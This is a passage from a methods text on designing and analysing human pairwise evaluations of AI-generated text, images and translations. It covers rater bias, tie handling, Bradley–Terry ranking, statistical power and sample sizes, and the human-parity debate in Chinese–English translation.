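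Researchers can at least measure how often raters see through the blinding by asking them, after all the votes are in, which outputs they think a machine made. Counting only the votes of people who guessed wrong introduces a new bias, because many raters assume that the better text must be the human one, so their guesses partly follow from their preferences. Researchers can also convert all outputs to plain text, but if users will see bullets, removing them means testing a different product. This can matter, since answers in bulleted lists scored higher for overall quality than essays or news-style answers in Gienapp and colleagues' study.

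The script study largely avoided these problems because both scripts came from the same base model with different training. A student might have noticed that one set of scripts was wordier, but would have had no reason to connect that with either method.

### Wording the question

Raters who are asked only "Which is better?" must each decide what counts. Tian and colleagues told the students to read the request and both complete scripts, and to consider whether each script fulfilled the request, held together as a story, could be filmed, and worked as drama. The students then gave one overall verdict and could add written reasons.

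Gienapp and colleagues instead asked seven separate questions about each pair, such as which answer was easier to follow and which covered more aspects of the topic. Crowd workers' judgments on the seven questions were related but clearly different, with an average correlation between questions (Kendall's τ) of 0.37. The correlation was highest between breadth and depth of coverage, at 0.57, and lowest between breadth and ease of following, at 0.18. Separate questions therefore provide information that a single verdict does not, but they take longer.

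The seven questions left out factual correctness because workers would have had to check each answer closely against its sources. A well-organised answer with a false claim could win on all seven, so if accuracy matters, someone has to check it separately.

### Sides and ties

Some raters lean toward whichever output they see first. If a fifth of all votes go to the left-hand text regardless of its content, a system A that always appears on the left will win 60% of comparisons against an equally good system B. Tian and colleagues prevented this by balancing the order for each student. Of the 12 pairs a student saw for each type of video, the adaptive version came first in six and second in six.

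Balancing left and right positions removes the unfair advantage, but careless votes still move the result toward 50%. If attentive raters would choose A 70% of the time, and the same fifth of votes go to the left-hand output regardless of quality, A's win rate falls to 66%.

Researchers can check for such habits by showing some pairs in both orders, as Gienapp and colleagues did with 377 pairs. If workers had favoured one side, agreement would have been higher within each order than across both, but it was practically the same (α of 0.18 and 0.20 within the orders, 0.18 across them). Gienapp and colleagues also randomised the sequence of pairs and compared the first half of each questionnaire with the second, which would have revealed fatigue or learning. Again, they found almost no difference.

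Whether to allow ties depends on the raters and on how close the outputs are. In Gienapp and colleagues' study, about a fifth of the pairs were so similar that no answer won a majority of the five workers on most of the seven questions. Three members of the research team then judged 30 of these pairs and agreed hardly any better, with an α of 0.03. They chose the neutral option more often than the crowd workers, who tended to pick a side even when the outputs differed little. A tie rate can therefore reflect the raters' willingness to admit doubt as well as the similarity of the outputs.

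If raters pick at random when they can't decide, forcing a choice adds noise but does not bias the win rate. Tian and colleagues allowed ties but told the students to use them only when they could not distinguish the scripts' overall quality, which discourages using ties to avoid a difficult judgment.

### Pairs or scales

Rating each output separately takes far fewer judgments than comparing every pair. Gienapp and colleagues tested whether the extra comparisons are worth making. In their main study, 420 crowd workers made 47,320 pairwise judgments, five for each of 1,352 pairs on each of seven qualities. In a pilot with 1,645 judgments, other workers rated 47 answers individually on the same qualities, using four-point scales.

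| Judgments | Agreement (α) |
|---|---|
| Pairs, all workers | 0.19 |
| Pairs, weakest workers removed | 0.41 |
| Pairs, weakest workers and near-identical pairs removed | 0.48 |
| Scales, same correction for weak workers | 0.21 |

A statistical model estimated each worker's competence from everyone's answers, and the researchers removed roughly the lowest quarter. This filtering explains part of the rise in agreement from 0.19 to 0.41, because the model gives low scores to workers who often disagree with the rest, and removing them raises agreement. But the scale ratings were filtered the same way and reached only 0.21. The pilot was small, so the exact gap is uncertain, but it is large enough to favour pairwise comparisons for finding out which system is better.

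A pairwise comparison cannot show whether either output is good. If both translations of a medicine label give the wrong dose, one of them will still win. Gienapp and colleagues used pairwise votes to rank the six answers on each topic, then graded them from 6 for the best to 1 for the worst. For overall quality, GPT-4o's answers averaged 4.2 and the crowd workers' answers averaged 2.8. Because the grades come from ranks, the average over all answers is always 3.5, however good or bad they are.

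A win rate is also a poor measure of how much better the winner is. If system A's texts are identical to B's except for one extra typo in each, attentive raters will choose B almost every time, even though the difference is trivial. Tian and colleagues' results include a less extreme case. GPT-5.4 gave the adaptive version an average quality score of 75.8 out of 100 and the fixed version 72.0, while students gave the adaptive version a win rate of 71%. The scores and the win rate come from different judges and partly from different scripts, but they show how a modest gap in quality can produce a large majority in pairwise votes. The strongest large model in the same test scored 91, and comparing the two smaller models only with each other could not have shown how far they fell below it.

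A study can fill these gaps with little extra work by adding a "both are unacceptable" option, by asking whether the winner is slightly or much better, or by having raters score a random sample of the outputs on a scale.

### Selecting and training raters

Crowdsourcing platforms let researchers filter workers by their record. Gienapp and colleagues required English as a first language, at least 500 completed tasks and an approval rate above 99%, and paid about $13 an hour. They rejected any questionnaire of 15 pairs completed in less than ten minutes, or less than 20 seconds per text. This filter is crude, but it catches people who could not have read the material.

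A stricter method is to test raters before the main task. In *Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) put 200 crowd workers through a qualification test and then a longer task to see who could sustain the quality, and kept 12. Those 12 agreed well with each other on summaries, but agreed with experts less well than the researchers had hoped. Screening for agreement finds people who apply the instructions consistently, but they can all miss the same errors. A group selected this way may be well suited to finding mistakes in summaries, but it is a poor sample of ordinary readers if the question is which summary the public likes.

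Brief training has done little to help lay raters recognise machine-written text. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021), non-experts did no better than chance at telling human stories, news articles and recipes from those written by the language model GPT-3. The researchers then tried three kinds of short training: detailed instructions, annotated examples, and human and machine texts side by side. Accuracy rose to 55% at best, and the gain was not reliable across the three kinds of text. This shows that a few minutes of examples won't turn a lay rater into an expert, but not that training raters is useless, because recognising a machine's writing is a different skill from judging quality.

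Attention checks catch raters who stop reading partway through. In a simple check, one of the two outputs answers a different prompt, so anyone who has read both will choose the other. Repeating an earlier pair with the sides swapped shows whether a rater is consistent. Each check should have an obvious answer, because if the answer depends on taste, researchers will remove raters for disagreeing with them.

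Raters may also hand the work to a chatbot. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026). Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed answers produced by a language model. The share was 60% among researchers with more than five years' experience, so some of the less experienced researchers had probably missed such answers. The most common signs were an AI-like style and suspiciously fast answers, each named by 28 of the 44. Nine of the 155 admitted to using AI to fill in the survey.

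These figures are for written answers and may not hold for votes. Choosing between two texts takes one click, so a worker gains less by handing the task to a chatbot. But the cheating would be harder to detect, because a click leaves no writing style to examine. If workers paste both texts into a chatbot and report its choice, the study is paying human raters for a language model's judgements.

The usual defences are imperfect. Among the researchers in the survey who had taken precautions, about two thirds had warned workers not to use language models, and about a third had disabled copying and pasting. Velutharambath and colleagues point out that a warning can give people the idea of using one. Morabito and colleagues put a button on each task page that people could not see but automated browsing programs could detect, and hid keywords that would show up if someone fed the page to a model.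 They also reviewed every submission by hand, without knowing which description the participant had seen, and replaced ten people. Hidden buttons and keywords can catch software that reads the page, but not someone who photographs the screen with a phone. For a small study, it may be simpler to watch raters work in person or hire people the researchers know.

### Counting the votes

The basic result is the win rate, with each tie usually counting as half a win:

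w = (wins + ½ × ties) / comparisons

Each student in the script study judged 36 pairs, so each of the 60 pairs received three votes. Two matching votes decided a pair. The adaptive version won 38 pairs and the fixed version won 13. The other nine were ties or had no majority because one student chose the adaptive script, one chose the fixed script and one called a tie. Counting each of these nine as half a win gives the adaptive version a win rate of (38 + 4.5)/60 = 70.8%, a preference margin δ of about 0.21. Agreement among the students was high, with an α of 0.71. Five computer scientists probably have more in common than five random viewers, so their agreement does not show that other people would agree with them.

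The win rate depends on how ties are counted. Dropping the nine undecided pairs raises the adaptive version's win rate to 38/51 = 74.5%, while treating them as failures to win lowers it to 38/60 = 63.3%. Each rule is defensible, so a researcher who chooses after seeing the votes can pick the one that gives the most flattering result. To prevent this, researchers can register the analysis in advance in a dated public document that sets the main question, the number of comparisons, the treatment of ties and the rules for excluding raters. Exclusion rules matter as much as the treatment of ties, since removing a quarter of the workers doubled the agreement in Gienapp and colleagues' data.

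A win rate also needs a margin of error. Tian and colleagues estimated it with a bootstrap. They drew 20 pairs of each video type at random from the 20 they had, allowing repeats, computed the win rate, and repeated this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results ran from 60.0% to 80.8%. These students therefore very likely prefer the adaptive version, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

The bootstrap drew new sets of pairs but kept the same five students, so the interval allows for luck in the choice of requests and not in the choice of raters. One student who likes long scripts will favour the wordier version again and again, and 36 votes from that student are worth less than 36 votes from different people. To allow for this, researchers can cluster the standard error by rater:

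SE = √(R/(R − 1)) × √(Σ(Wᵣ − nᵣw)²) / n

Here R is the number of raters, Wᵣ is the number of wins in rater r's votes (ties counting half), nᵣ is the number of votes that rater cast, and n is the total number of votes. Each term in the sum measures how far the wins in one rater's votes are from the number expected at the overall win rate.

Suppose five raters cast 36 votes each and choose system A 30, 28, 25, 22 and 20 times. A wins 125 of 180 votes, or 69.4%. Treating all 180 votes as independent gives a standard error of 3.4 points and a 95% interval from about 63% to 76%. The raters' counts differ from their average of 25 by 5, 3, 0, −3 and −5 votes, which gives a standard error clustered by rater of 5.1 points. With only five raters, the 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors each way instead of the usual 1.96, so it runs from about 55% to 84%.

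Votes on the same pair are related too, since every rater will vote against an unusually bad script. To generalise to new raters and new prompts, researchers can resample both in the bootstrap or use a statistical model with a term for each.

### Ranking more than two systems

With three or more systems, plain win rates can mislead, because a system can win more often by facing weaker opponents. Suppose A beats B in 36 of 60 comparisons, B beats C in 54 of 60, and nobody compares A with C. B then has a higher win rate (78 of 120, or 65%) than A (60%), even though it lost to A.

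The Bradley–Terry model corrects for the strength of the opposition. It gives each system a positive number, its strength s, and assumes that system i beats system j with probability

P(i beats j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

Only the ratios between strengths matter, so C's strength can be set to 1. B beats C nine times as often as it loses to C, so B's strength is 9. A beats B 1.5 times as often as it loses to B, so A's strength is 1.5 × 9 = 13.5. The model ranks A first and predicts that A would beat C in 13.5/(13.5 + 1) = 93% of comparisons, although no rater has seen that pair. Public chatbot leaderboards use the same idea to rank many models when most raters see only a few of them.

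The prediction for A against C assumes that one number per system explains every match-up. Suppose the researchers collect 60 comparisons of A with C, and A wins only 45. No set of strengths reproduces all three results exactly. A computer finds the best fit by starting with equal strengths and adjusting them until each system's expected number of wins equals its actual number. The best-fitting strengths are about 4.9 for A, 4.5 for B and 1 for C.

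| Comparison | Observed | Model |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 60% | 52% |
| B beats C | 90% | 82% |
| A beats C | 75% | 83% |

If the votes are independent, chance would produce a misfit this large only about once in 100. More likely, raters attend to different things in different pairs. For example, A and B might both be accurate, so raters choose A for its livelier style. C might be livelier still but full of errors that stand out more beside B's careful prose than beside A's. A still ranks first overall, but a developer choosing between A and B would do better to use the direct comparison, where A's lead is much clearer.

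Ties need a further term. The simplest approach counts each as half a win for both systems. Roger Davidson's extension of 1970 gives ties their own probability:

P(tie) = ν√(sᵢsⱼ) / (sᵢ + sⱼ + ν√(sᵢsⱼ))

The parameter ν measures how readily raters call a tie and is estimated along with the systems' strengths. If ν is 0.5, two equally strong systems tie in 20% of comparisons, and two systems whose strengths differ by a factor of nine tie in 13%. Gienapp and colleagues ranked their six answers per topic with a variant of the Bradley–Terry model that handles ties.

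The model also cannot give a finite strength estimate for a system that wins every comparison, because a higher strength would always fit a perfect record better. This happens easily in small studies. Analysts usually add a mild penalty on extreme strengths to keep the estimates finite, but the data then show only that the system is far ahead, not by how much.

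## How many raters and items are enough?

The number needed depends mainly on how much the two systems differ. If raters choose A over B in 90% of comparisons, about twenty votes will usually be enough to show the preference. If they choose A in 52%, several thousand may not be enough. Researchers can work out the number before they start by calculating statistical power, the probability that a study detects a difference of a given size if it exists.

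### From preference margin to sample size

Suppose that raters choose A with probability ½ + δ, where δ is the preference margin, and that researchers collect n independent votes, leaving out ties. The observed win rate then varies around ½ + δ with a standard deviation of about 1/(2√n). If the systems were equally good, the observed win rate would fall within 1.96 standard deviations of 50% in 95% of studies, so researchers call a result significant at the 5% level when it falls outside that range. For 90% power, the observed rate has to clear this threshold in nine studies out of ten, which means that the true rate must lie another 1.28 standard deviations beyond it:

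δ = (1.96 + 1.28) × 1/(2√n)

Solving for n gives

n = (1.96 + 1.28)² / (4δ²) ≈ 2.63/δ²

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) recommends this rule for planning pairwise studies. The constant falls from 2.63 to 1.96 for 80% power, a common minimum.

| True win rate | Margin δ | Votes for 80% power | Votes for 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.30 | 22 | 29 |
| 70% | 0.20 | 49 | 66 |
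| 65% | 0.15 | 87 | 117 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 196 | 263 |
| 55% | 0.05 | 785 | 1,050 |
| 52% | 0.02 | 4,900 | 6,570 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of votes needed. By this rule, the 60 pairs in the video-script study described earlier were enough to reliably detect a win rate of about 71%. The study found almost exactly that rate, and could easily have missed a smaller advantage.

The rule counts only decisive votes, so if a fifth of comparisons end in ties, getting 263 decisive votes takes about 329 comparisons. Ties are also most common between closely matched models, which need the most votes to tell apart. In Lee's data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users choose between two anonymous chatbots' answers, the median tie rate was 11% for all pairs of models with many votes and 21% for the most closely matched pairs.

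A study that is too small can also mislead when it finds a significant difference. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, give the example of two dialogue systems, one of which 65% of people prefer. A study of 100 people will detect this preference more than 80% of the time, and a study of 25 people only about 30% of the time. With 25 people, a result in favor of the better system is significant only if at least 18 of them (72%) choose it, so every such result exaggerates the true 65%. If only significant results get published, readers will see only the exaggerated ones.

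Small studies can even get the direction wrong. If A's true win rate is 52% and each study collects 100 votes, only about 5% of studies will reach significance, and B will be ahead in about one in eight of those.

### Close comparisons and null results

Lee applied the rule to four sets of human votes. MT-Bench is the fixed set of chatbot prompts that includes the Hawaii travel post, Pick-a-Pic contains votes on generated images, and people on BigCodeArena compare programs after running them. The table shows how many comparisons had a win rate between 40% and 60%, and how many votes a typical comparison in that range would need for 90% power.

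| Data | Comparisons | Close ones | Median margin of close ones | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 34 | 6 (18%) | 0.072 | about 510 |
| MT-Bench | 15 | 3 (20%) | 0.037 | about 1,900 |
| Pick-a-Pic | 5,016 | 710 (14%) | 0.045 | about 1,300 |
| BigCodeArena | 66 | 27 (41%) | 0.049 | about 1,100 |

Each Arena pair had at least 200 decisive votes, but 200 votes are enough to reliably detect only win rates of about 61% or more. According to Lee, pairs usually had no more than 500 votes.

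The shares for images and code are rough because Lee included comparisons with as few as ten decisive votes. Two equally popular pictures would split ten votes 5–5 or 6–4 only about two thirds of the time, so many true ties will look like clear wins. The Arena figures are more reliable, although they come from only six close pairs.

Most of the Arena comparisons needed few votes. The median margin was 0.32, a win rate of 82%, for which 26 votes are enough. But people rarely need a study to show that a strong chatbot beats a weak one. A developer comparing this month's version with last month's is more likely to face a close contest.

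A study that finds no significant difference between two systems, A and B, is weak evidence that they are equally good. If A's true win rate is 55%, a study with 100 votes will miss the difference 83% of the time. If A wins 52 of the 100 votes, the 95% interval for its win rate runs from 42% to 62%, so A might be clearly worse than B or clearly better.

To show that two systems are practically equal, researchers have to decide how large a difference they can ignore, then show that the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. Suppose they would ignore any win rate between 45% and 55%. Even if the systems really are equal, researchers need about 1,300 independent votes for a 90% chance that the 95% confidence interval fits inside that range. Showing equality to within 5 points takes somewhat more votes than detecting a 5-point difference.

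### Why votes are not independent

The rule assumes that votes are independent, as if a new person judged a new pair every time. Real studies use the same raters repeatedly, and many votes from one person provide less information than the same number from different people, as with the students in the script study.

The within-rater correlation ρ measures how alike one rater's votes are, compared with votes from different raters. If each rater casts m votes, the variance of the win rate grows by a factor called the design effect:

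D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of votes by D gives the number of independent votes they are worth. Suppose 10 experts each judge 30 different pairs and ρ is 0.05. Then D = 1 + 29 × 0.05 = 2.45, and the 300 votes are worth 300/2.45 ≈ 122. The smallest win rate the study can detect with 90% power rises from about 59% to 65%. With only ten experts, the significance threshold should be a little stricter than 1.96 standard deviations, which raises the figure to about 66%.

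Even a correlation of 0.05 means that the rates at which individual experts choose A have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. If the average rate is 60%, an expert who chooses A half the time and another who chooses it 70% of the time are both typical.

Asking the same experts for more votes soon stops helping. However many pairs they judge, R raters provide at most as much information as R/ρ independent votes, so ten experts with a ρ of 0.05 are equivalent to at most 200 independent votes. The next table shows how many votes it takes to detect a win rate of 60% with 90% power at the same ρ, if every vote is on a different pair.

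| Raters | Votes per rater | Total votes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | not achievable | – |
| 14 | 294 | 4,116 |
| 20 | 37 | 740 |
| 50 | 7 | 350 |
| 263 | 1 | 263 |

Increasing the number of raters from 14 to 20 cuts the total by more than four fifths. This matters most for expert studies, where researchers are tempted to collect as many votes as possible from a few people.

Lee reports that correlation between votes made practically no difference in the Arena data. But that check covered only votes on the same prompt, and over 99.9% of prompts appeared just once for a given pair of models, so there were almost no votes to correlate. Lee did not test whether votes by the same user were related.

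Votes on the same item are correlated too. If each rater casts m votes and each item receives k votes, the design effect becomes

D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ_rater + (k − 1)ρ_item

The within-item correlation is roughly the inter-rater agreement α, since both measure how much more alike two votes are when they concern the same item. High agreement suggests that the raters are reliable, but it also means that a second vote on an item mostly repeats the first. In the script study, with three votes per pair and an α of 0.71, the students' 180 votes are equivalent to about 74 independent votes under the formula, even before accounting for each student's personal taste.

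*DramaGrow* (Zhang and Su, 2026) tests how well language models judge five-episode Chinese short dramas, using human votes as the standard. Five raters, two of them with professional experience in drama, compared versions written by different models. They judged 96 pairs in a first round and 135 in a second, which produced 480 and 675 records. Zhang and Su count the data as 96 and 135 pairs and describe the records as correlated observations.

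Counting only pairs is slightly too strict, because five votes on a pair carry more information than one. With the agreement found in the first round (a κ of 0.56), the 480 records are equivalent to about 150 independent votes under the formula, again without allowing for personal taste. But the pairs are not fully independent either, because the 135 pairs in the second round came from only 16 story settings, and a setting that suits one model will help it in several pairs. Zhang and Su therefore resampled whole settings when they computed their intervals.

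They also decided that one version in a pair needs at least four of five votes to count as preferred. Removing any one rater from a 4–1 vote leaves the same winner, but removing a member of the majority from a 3–2 vote produces a tie, and 3 of the 10 possible three-person panels would reverse the result.

These figures follow from arithmetic and would hold for any panel of five. A 4–1 vote is still not strong evidence about a pair, because five people tossing coins would produce a majority of at least 4–1 in 37.5% of cases. The votes on all 135 pairs together are better evidence. The raters were unanimous on 81 pairs, compared with about 8 expected from coin tosses, so they clearly shared preferences. This does not show that five other people would share them, and Zhang and Su note that another panel might draw the line between preference and disagreement elsewhere.

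### More items or more raters per item

Researchers with money for 300 votes could collect one vote on each of 300 items, or ten votes on each of 30. Suppose 30 raters cast ten votes each and the within-rater correlation is 0.05. The table shows how many independent votes the 300 are equivalent to at two levels of agreement. The lower is about what the crowd workers comparing search answers reached before filtering, and the higher is close to that of the students reading scripts.

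| Design | Worth at α = 0.2 | Worth at α = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 items, 1 vote each | 207 | 207 |
| 100 items, 3 votes each | 162 | 105 |
| 30 items, 10 votes each | 92 | 39 |

For a win rate, new items are the better purchase, and the advantage grows with agreement.

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reached the same conclusion by using real ratings to simulate repeated evaluations with a fixed number of ratings. System rankings were consistently more stable when each document had one rating than when half as many documents had two ratings each.

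Card and colleagues seem to recommend the opposite, since they advise using more workers per item. They examined 117 rating-scale comparisons from 41 papers at a 2019 conference on language processing. The most common design had 3 workers and 100 items. To find out what such a study can detect, they used four large datasets to estimate how much ratings vary between workers and between items, then simulated experiments with that much variation.

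With the variation typical of most of the datasets, the common design reached 80% power only if the systems differed by at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a very large gap, equal to 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Even with unusually consistent workers, detecting a difference of 0.05 with 100 items took at least ten ratings per item.

The two recommendations are compatible if the main problem is too few raters. When the same three workers rate every item, one worker's preference for a system affects a third of the data, and adding items cannot correct that. Adding workers to each item helps because it brings in new people. A study can get the same benefit by collecting one rating per item and dividing the items among many raters, which also leaves money for new items.

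The best balance between items and ratings per item also depends on what researchers compute from the ratings. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) simulated two models that predict how people rate online comments, for example for toxicity, and compared the predictions with human ratings. When they scored the models by average error, it often worked best to spend a fixed budget on many ratings per item, in some cases as many as 100. When they counted the items on which each model came closer to the human average, more items with fewer ratings each worked better.

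Homan and colleagues explain the difference by noting that any slight shift in an item's average rating changes the average error, but it changes a win only if it reverses the order of the two models. Their "wins" are comparisons with an average human rating, so they only loosely resemble votes between two stories. The result also depends on how the ratings are resampled. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), a different method cut the number of ratings needed per item from 100 to 40 for two such measures, at the same total of 1,000 ratings.

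Several votes per item are still worth collecting when items are scarce, or when researchers need a verdict on each item, for example to test an automatic metric against it. Measuring agreement also requires more than one rater on some items, so a study can give most items one vote and a random subset three or more.

### Prompts and raters for image models

*Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Otani, Togashi and colleagues, 2023) tested how many prompts are needed to rank image models. Crowd workers rated pictures that four models generated from 1,000 photo captions, with three ratings per picture on five-point scales. The researchers then drew smaller sets of captions at random, 500 times for each size, and recomputed the scores. With few captions, the ranges of the models' scores overlapped widely, so the ranking could change with the choice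 of captions.

Otani and colleagues put the number of captions needed at more than 100 in their detailed analysis and more than 500 in their review of earlier papers. The two numbers may differ because the gaps between models depended on what was rated. The closest two models were 0.37 points apart on realism but only 0.18 apart on how well the picture matched the caption, and detecting a gap half as wide takes about four times as many captions. Otani and colleagues also found that many earlier studies tested fewer than 100 pictures per model.

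They also collected 60 ratings for each picture in a small set based on 13 captions. When they sampled only a few of these ratings, the generated pictures sometimes appeared to match the captions better than the real photographs, although the photographs scored higher on the full set of ratings.

In *ImagenHub*, Ku, Li and colleagues (2023) ran a pilot in which ten people rated 15 pictures from the image generator Midjourney. The average score stayed around 0.70 however many raters they included, while agreement (α) fell from about 0.70 with three raters to 0.64 with ten. They settled on three raters per model, which they considered an efficient choice.

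The pilot only weakly supports that number, because it covered one model and so could not show whether three raters can tell two models apart. An average over ten raters is more precise than an average over three, even if the ten agree slightly less, so the fall in α is not a reason to use fewer raters. In the main study, each worker rated a whole set of 150 to 200 pictures, so one person's strictness could affect a model's entire score. DALL-E 3 scored 0.76 and Midjourney 0.73, with standard deviations of 0.08 and 0.07. Three raters are enough to tell either model from one that scores 0.50, but not to tell the two apart.

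### Noise and bias

Extra votes reduce noise, including the noise from careless raters. If a share c of the votes are random, the margin shrinks from δ to (1 − c)δ, and the study needs 1/(1 − c)² times as many votes. That is 1.56 times as many if 20% of the votes are random. If half are random, a true win rate of 60% looks like 55%, and the study needs four times as many votes, which may still be affordable with crowd workers.

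Extra votes do not reduce bias, the gap between what the sampled raters prefer on average and what the researchers want to know. Suppose 60% of lay raters prefer translation system A, but only 40% of professional translators do. Ten thousand independent lay votes will put A's win rate very close to 60%. That result accurately reflects what the public likes, but if researchers use it to predict what translators would choose, they will pick the wrong system with high statistical confidence.

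If lay and expert win rates differ, lay votes can replace only a limited number of expert votes. The average squared error of a win rate from n independent votes is about 0.25/n, and a difference of b between lay and expert win rates adds b² to the error of the lay estimate. Even an unlimited number of lay votes therefore has a squared error of b², the same as 0.25/b² independent expert votes. If the difference is 10 percentage points, no number of lay votes is more accurate than 25 expert votes. The limit is 100 expert votes at 5 points and 625 at 2 points. Researchers need at least some expert votes to estimate this difference.

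Carelessness can produce bias as well as noise, especially on rating scales. Otani and colleagues asked groups of crowd workers, each screened differently, to rate the same 200 pictures, half of them generated and half real. Workers chosen only for their age and record of completed tasks rated the generated pictures 3.81 out of 5 for realism on average. Workers with Amazon's "Masters" label, which marks strong past performance, gave them 2.65. Requiring the first group to live in an English-speaking country lowered its average to 2.83. More ratings from the loosely screened group would have made its average more precise without correcting the bias.

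Homan and colleagues point out that a significance test estimates the risk of sampling error but does not account for a sample that represents the wrong population.

### Planning a study

Researchers first decide whose preferences count and the smallest win rate that would change a decision. They then run a pilot to get a first estimate of the margin, for which Lee suggests 30 to 100 decisive votes. In Lee's example, one system wins 56% of 50 pilot votes. This is a margin of 0.06 above 50%, so the main study needs 2.63/0.06² ≈ 731 votes.

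That figure is much less certain than it looks, because the 95% interval for 28 wins out of 50 runs from 42% to 70%. If the true rate is 70%, 66 votes are enough, but if it is 50%, there is no difference to detect. Card and colleagues recommend calculating statistical power for a range of plausible differences instead of relying on one. A pilot gives more dependable estimates of practical quantities, such as how often raters call a tie and how long a comparison takes.

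Suppose a team pilots a comparison of two story generators with 100 votes: 51 for A, 34 for B and 15 ties. A wins 60% of the decisive votes, so the rule gives 263 decisive votes. If the team expects a within-rater correlation of 0.05 and can recruit 50 raters, it needs 350 decisive votes, or about 412 comparisons including ties. The drama raters in Zhang and Su's first round took about five minutes per comparison, and at that pace the study would take 34 hours of reading. With 20 raters, the team would need 871 comparisons and 73 hours.

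If A's true win rate is only 55%, the study needs the equivalent of 1,050 independent votes, but 50 raters with this correlation can provide the equivalent of at most 1,000, however many votes each casts. The study is therefore feasible if the team only cares about win rates of 60% or more, but not if it also needs to detect 55%.

For designs that don't fit a formula, Card and colleagues recommend simulation. Researchers write a short program that generates votes using an assumed win rate and assumed differences among raters and among items. They run the planned analysis on thousands of simulated datasets, and the power is the share that give a significant result in the right direction.

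If the required number is out of reach, the team can recruit more raters, compare fewer systems or use an automatic metric to reduce the number of human votes needed. It rarely helps to concentrate votes on the types of prompt where the systems seem to differ most. When Lee replayed existing votes this way, average power rose only from 6.7% to 8.1% on MT-Bench and did not rise on Chatbot Arena. A win rate from prompts selected this way would also no longer describe ordinary use.

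Lee also suggests using a curated set of prompts, but the evidence that this makes differences easier to detect is mixed. With equal numbers of votes, differences were easier to detect on MT-Bench than on Chatbot Arena, but the median margin across all pairs was slightly smaller on MT-Bench (0.29 against 0.32).

The team should fix the number of votes in advance. If it tests the result at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant one, the chance of declaring a winner between two equal systems rises from 5% to about 14%. If it collects fewer votes than the rule requires, it can report the smallest win rate the study could have detected, so readers do not mistake an inconclusive result for a tie.

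## Do crowd workers and professional translators rank translations alike?

Researchers have had lay raters and experts judge the same translations, which makes it possible to measure how much the two groups differ. Their rankings of machine translation systems range from almost identical to having little in common. For several years the sharpest disagreement was over whether machines translated as well as people, which began with a claim from Microsoft.

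### The claim of human parity

In March 2018, Microsoft (2018) announced that its researchers believed they had built the first system to translate sentences from Chinese news into English as well as a person. Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) reported the evidence in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*. They hired bilingual crowd workers, who saw a Chinese sentence with one English translation and moved a slider between 0 and 100 to rate how accurately it conveyed the meaning. The sentences came in random order, without the rest of the article.

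Hassan and colleagues defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores for machine and human translations. Their best system averaged 69.0 and a professional translation 68.5, with at least 1,827 ratings for each. With averages this close and so many ratings, a shortage of ratings was not the main problem. The workers could also tell some translations apart, since they gave only 62.1 to a second human translation. This was the official reference from the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs an annual competition for translation systems, and Hassan and colleagues already suspected that it contained errors.

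It was unclear whether bilingual crowd workers who saw one sentence at a time could detect the remaining differences between a good machine translation and a good human one.

### Professionals and whole articles

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, gave the same human and machine translations to professional translators with at least three years' experience. The translators compared either single sentences or whole articles, and chose the better version or called a tie. Four of them judged accuracy against the Chinese source, while four others saw only the two translations and judged which was better English. The table shows how many of the votes, excluding ties, went to the human translation.

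| Question | Single sentences | Whole articles |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate? | 86 of 189 (46%) | 104 of 178 (58%) |
| Better English? | 106 of 172 (62%) | 99 of 143 (69%) |

All of these preferences are statistically significant except the one for accuracy in single sentences. There, the professionals did no better than the crowd workers at telling human from machine translation, and they needed the whole article to see a difference. One article was about a new app, which the human translator consistently called "WeChat Move the Car". The machine translation had "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move" within six sentences, and a rater who sees only one of those sentences cannot notice the inconsistency.

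The study was small. Only two translators supplied the votes on the accuracy of single sentences, because Läubli and colleagues discarded the votes of two others who had seen some of the same text in full articles. Agreement between raters was also low, with a κ between 0.13 and 0.32.

Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, compared experts and non-experts directly. Two professional translators and three bilingual researchers in language technology ranked three translations of each sentence: the human one, Microsoft's and Google's. They worked through each article in order and could see the neighbouring source sentences. A method called TrueSkill, which serves the same purpose as the Bradley–Terry model, converted the rankings into scores. These are the scores for articles originally written in Chinese:

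| Translation | Professionals | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 2.25 | 1.32 |
| Microsoft | 1.20 | 0.94 |
| Google | −3.46 | −2.27 |

Both groups ranked the translations in the same order, but the human translation's lead over Microsoft was significant only among the professionals. The researchers agreed with each other less (κ of 0.13, against 0.25), and noisier votes pull all scores closer together. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because the gaps shrank unequally. The human translation's lead over Google was 37% smaller among the researchers than among the professionals, and its lead over Microsoft was 63% smaller. With only five raters, though, personal taste could produce such a pattern. Native language may also have mattered, since all three researchers were native Chinese speakers and one of the professionals was a native English speaker.

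Part of the parity result came from the test sentences rather than the raters. Half of the Chinese sentences had been translated from English, and translated text tends to be simpler than original writing. On those sentences, Toral and colleagues found Microsoft's system slightly but not significantly ahead of the human translation.

Whether a machine translation reaches parity also depends on which professional translation it is compared with. Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020), in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, ordered a second professional translation, which the agency edited heavily to make it read well. Professional raters found the first translation more accurate in 64% of articles and the second in 27%. When they compared the second translation with Microsoft's machine translation, accuracy votes split 50% to 41%, not a significant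 difference.

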